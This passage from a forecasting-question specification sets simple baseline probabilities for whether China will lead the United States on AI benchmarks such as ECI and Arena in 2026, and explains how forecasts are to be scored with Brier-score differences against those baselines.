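| China has begun a run of five Mondays ahead on two of the three measures (Part A of the model question) | 5% | 10% |
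| China is ahead on two of the three measures on that date | 2.5% | 5% |
| The American lead on the ECI is smaller than on 1 January | 50% | 50% |
| The American lead on the ECI is at least 5 points smaller than on 1 January | 8% | 16% |
| The American lead on Arena is smaller than on 1 January | 50% | 50% |

The figures for Part A spread the 10 per cent base rate evenly over the year. The figures for a single date are half as large, as in a random walk without drift. The benchmarks for the ECI gap also assume no drift, with a yearly spread of 5 points. They are deliberately simple, and a forecaster who has thought about chips, release dates and AI-assisted research should be able to beat them over time.

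Both ECI gaps should come from the table Epoch AI has published on the day of the check, so that a rescaling affects them alike. Each gap should include only models that were out on its date. The Intelligence Index has no gap row because its version changes often. Its scores appear within a day or so of a major release, so it would have been the best candidate if it had kept one version for all of 2026.

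The score for each cell is the benchmark's Brier score minus the forecaster's, so a positive number means the forecaster did better. Suppose a forecaster gives China a 2 per cent chance of being ahead on 31 December, and a 30 per cent chance that the ECI gap will be smaller. If the United States is still ahead and the gap has widened, the forecaster scores 0.0021 on the lead and 0.16 on the gap, about 76 times as much. A single total would therefore measure almost entirely how well the forecaster predicted the gap. The lead and the gap should have separate totals, and the lead total will need many years, or many other questions about rare events, before it can show much about anyone's skill.
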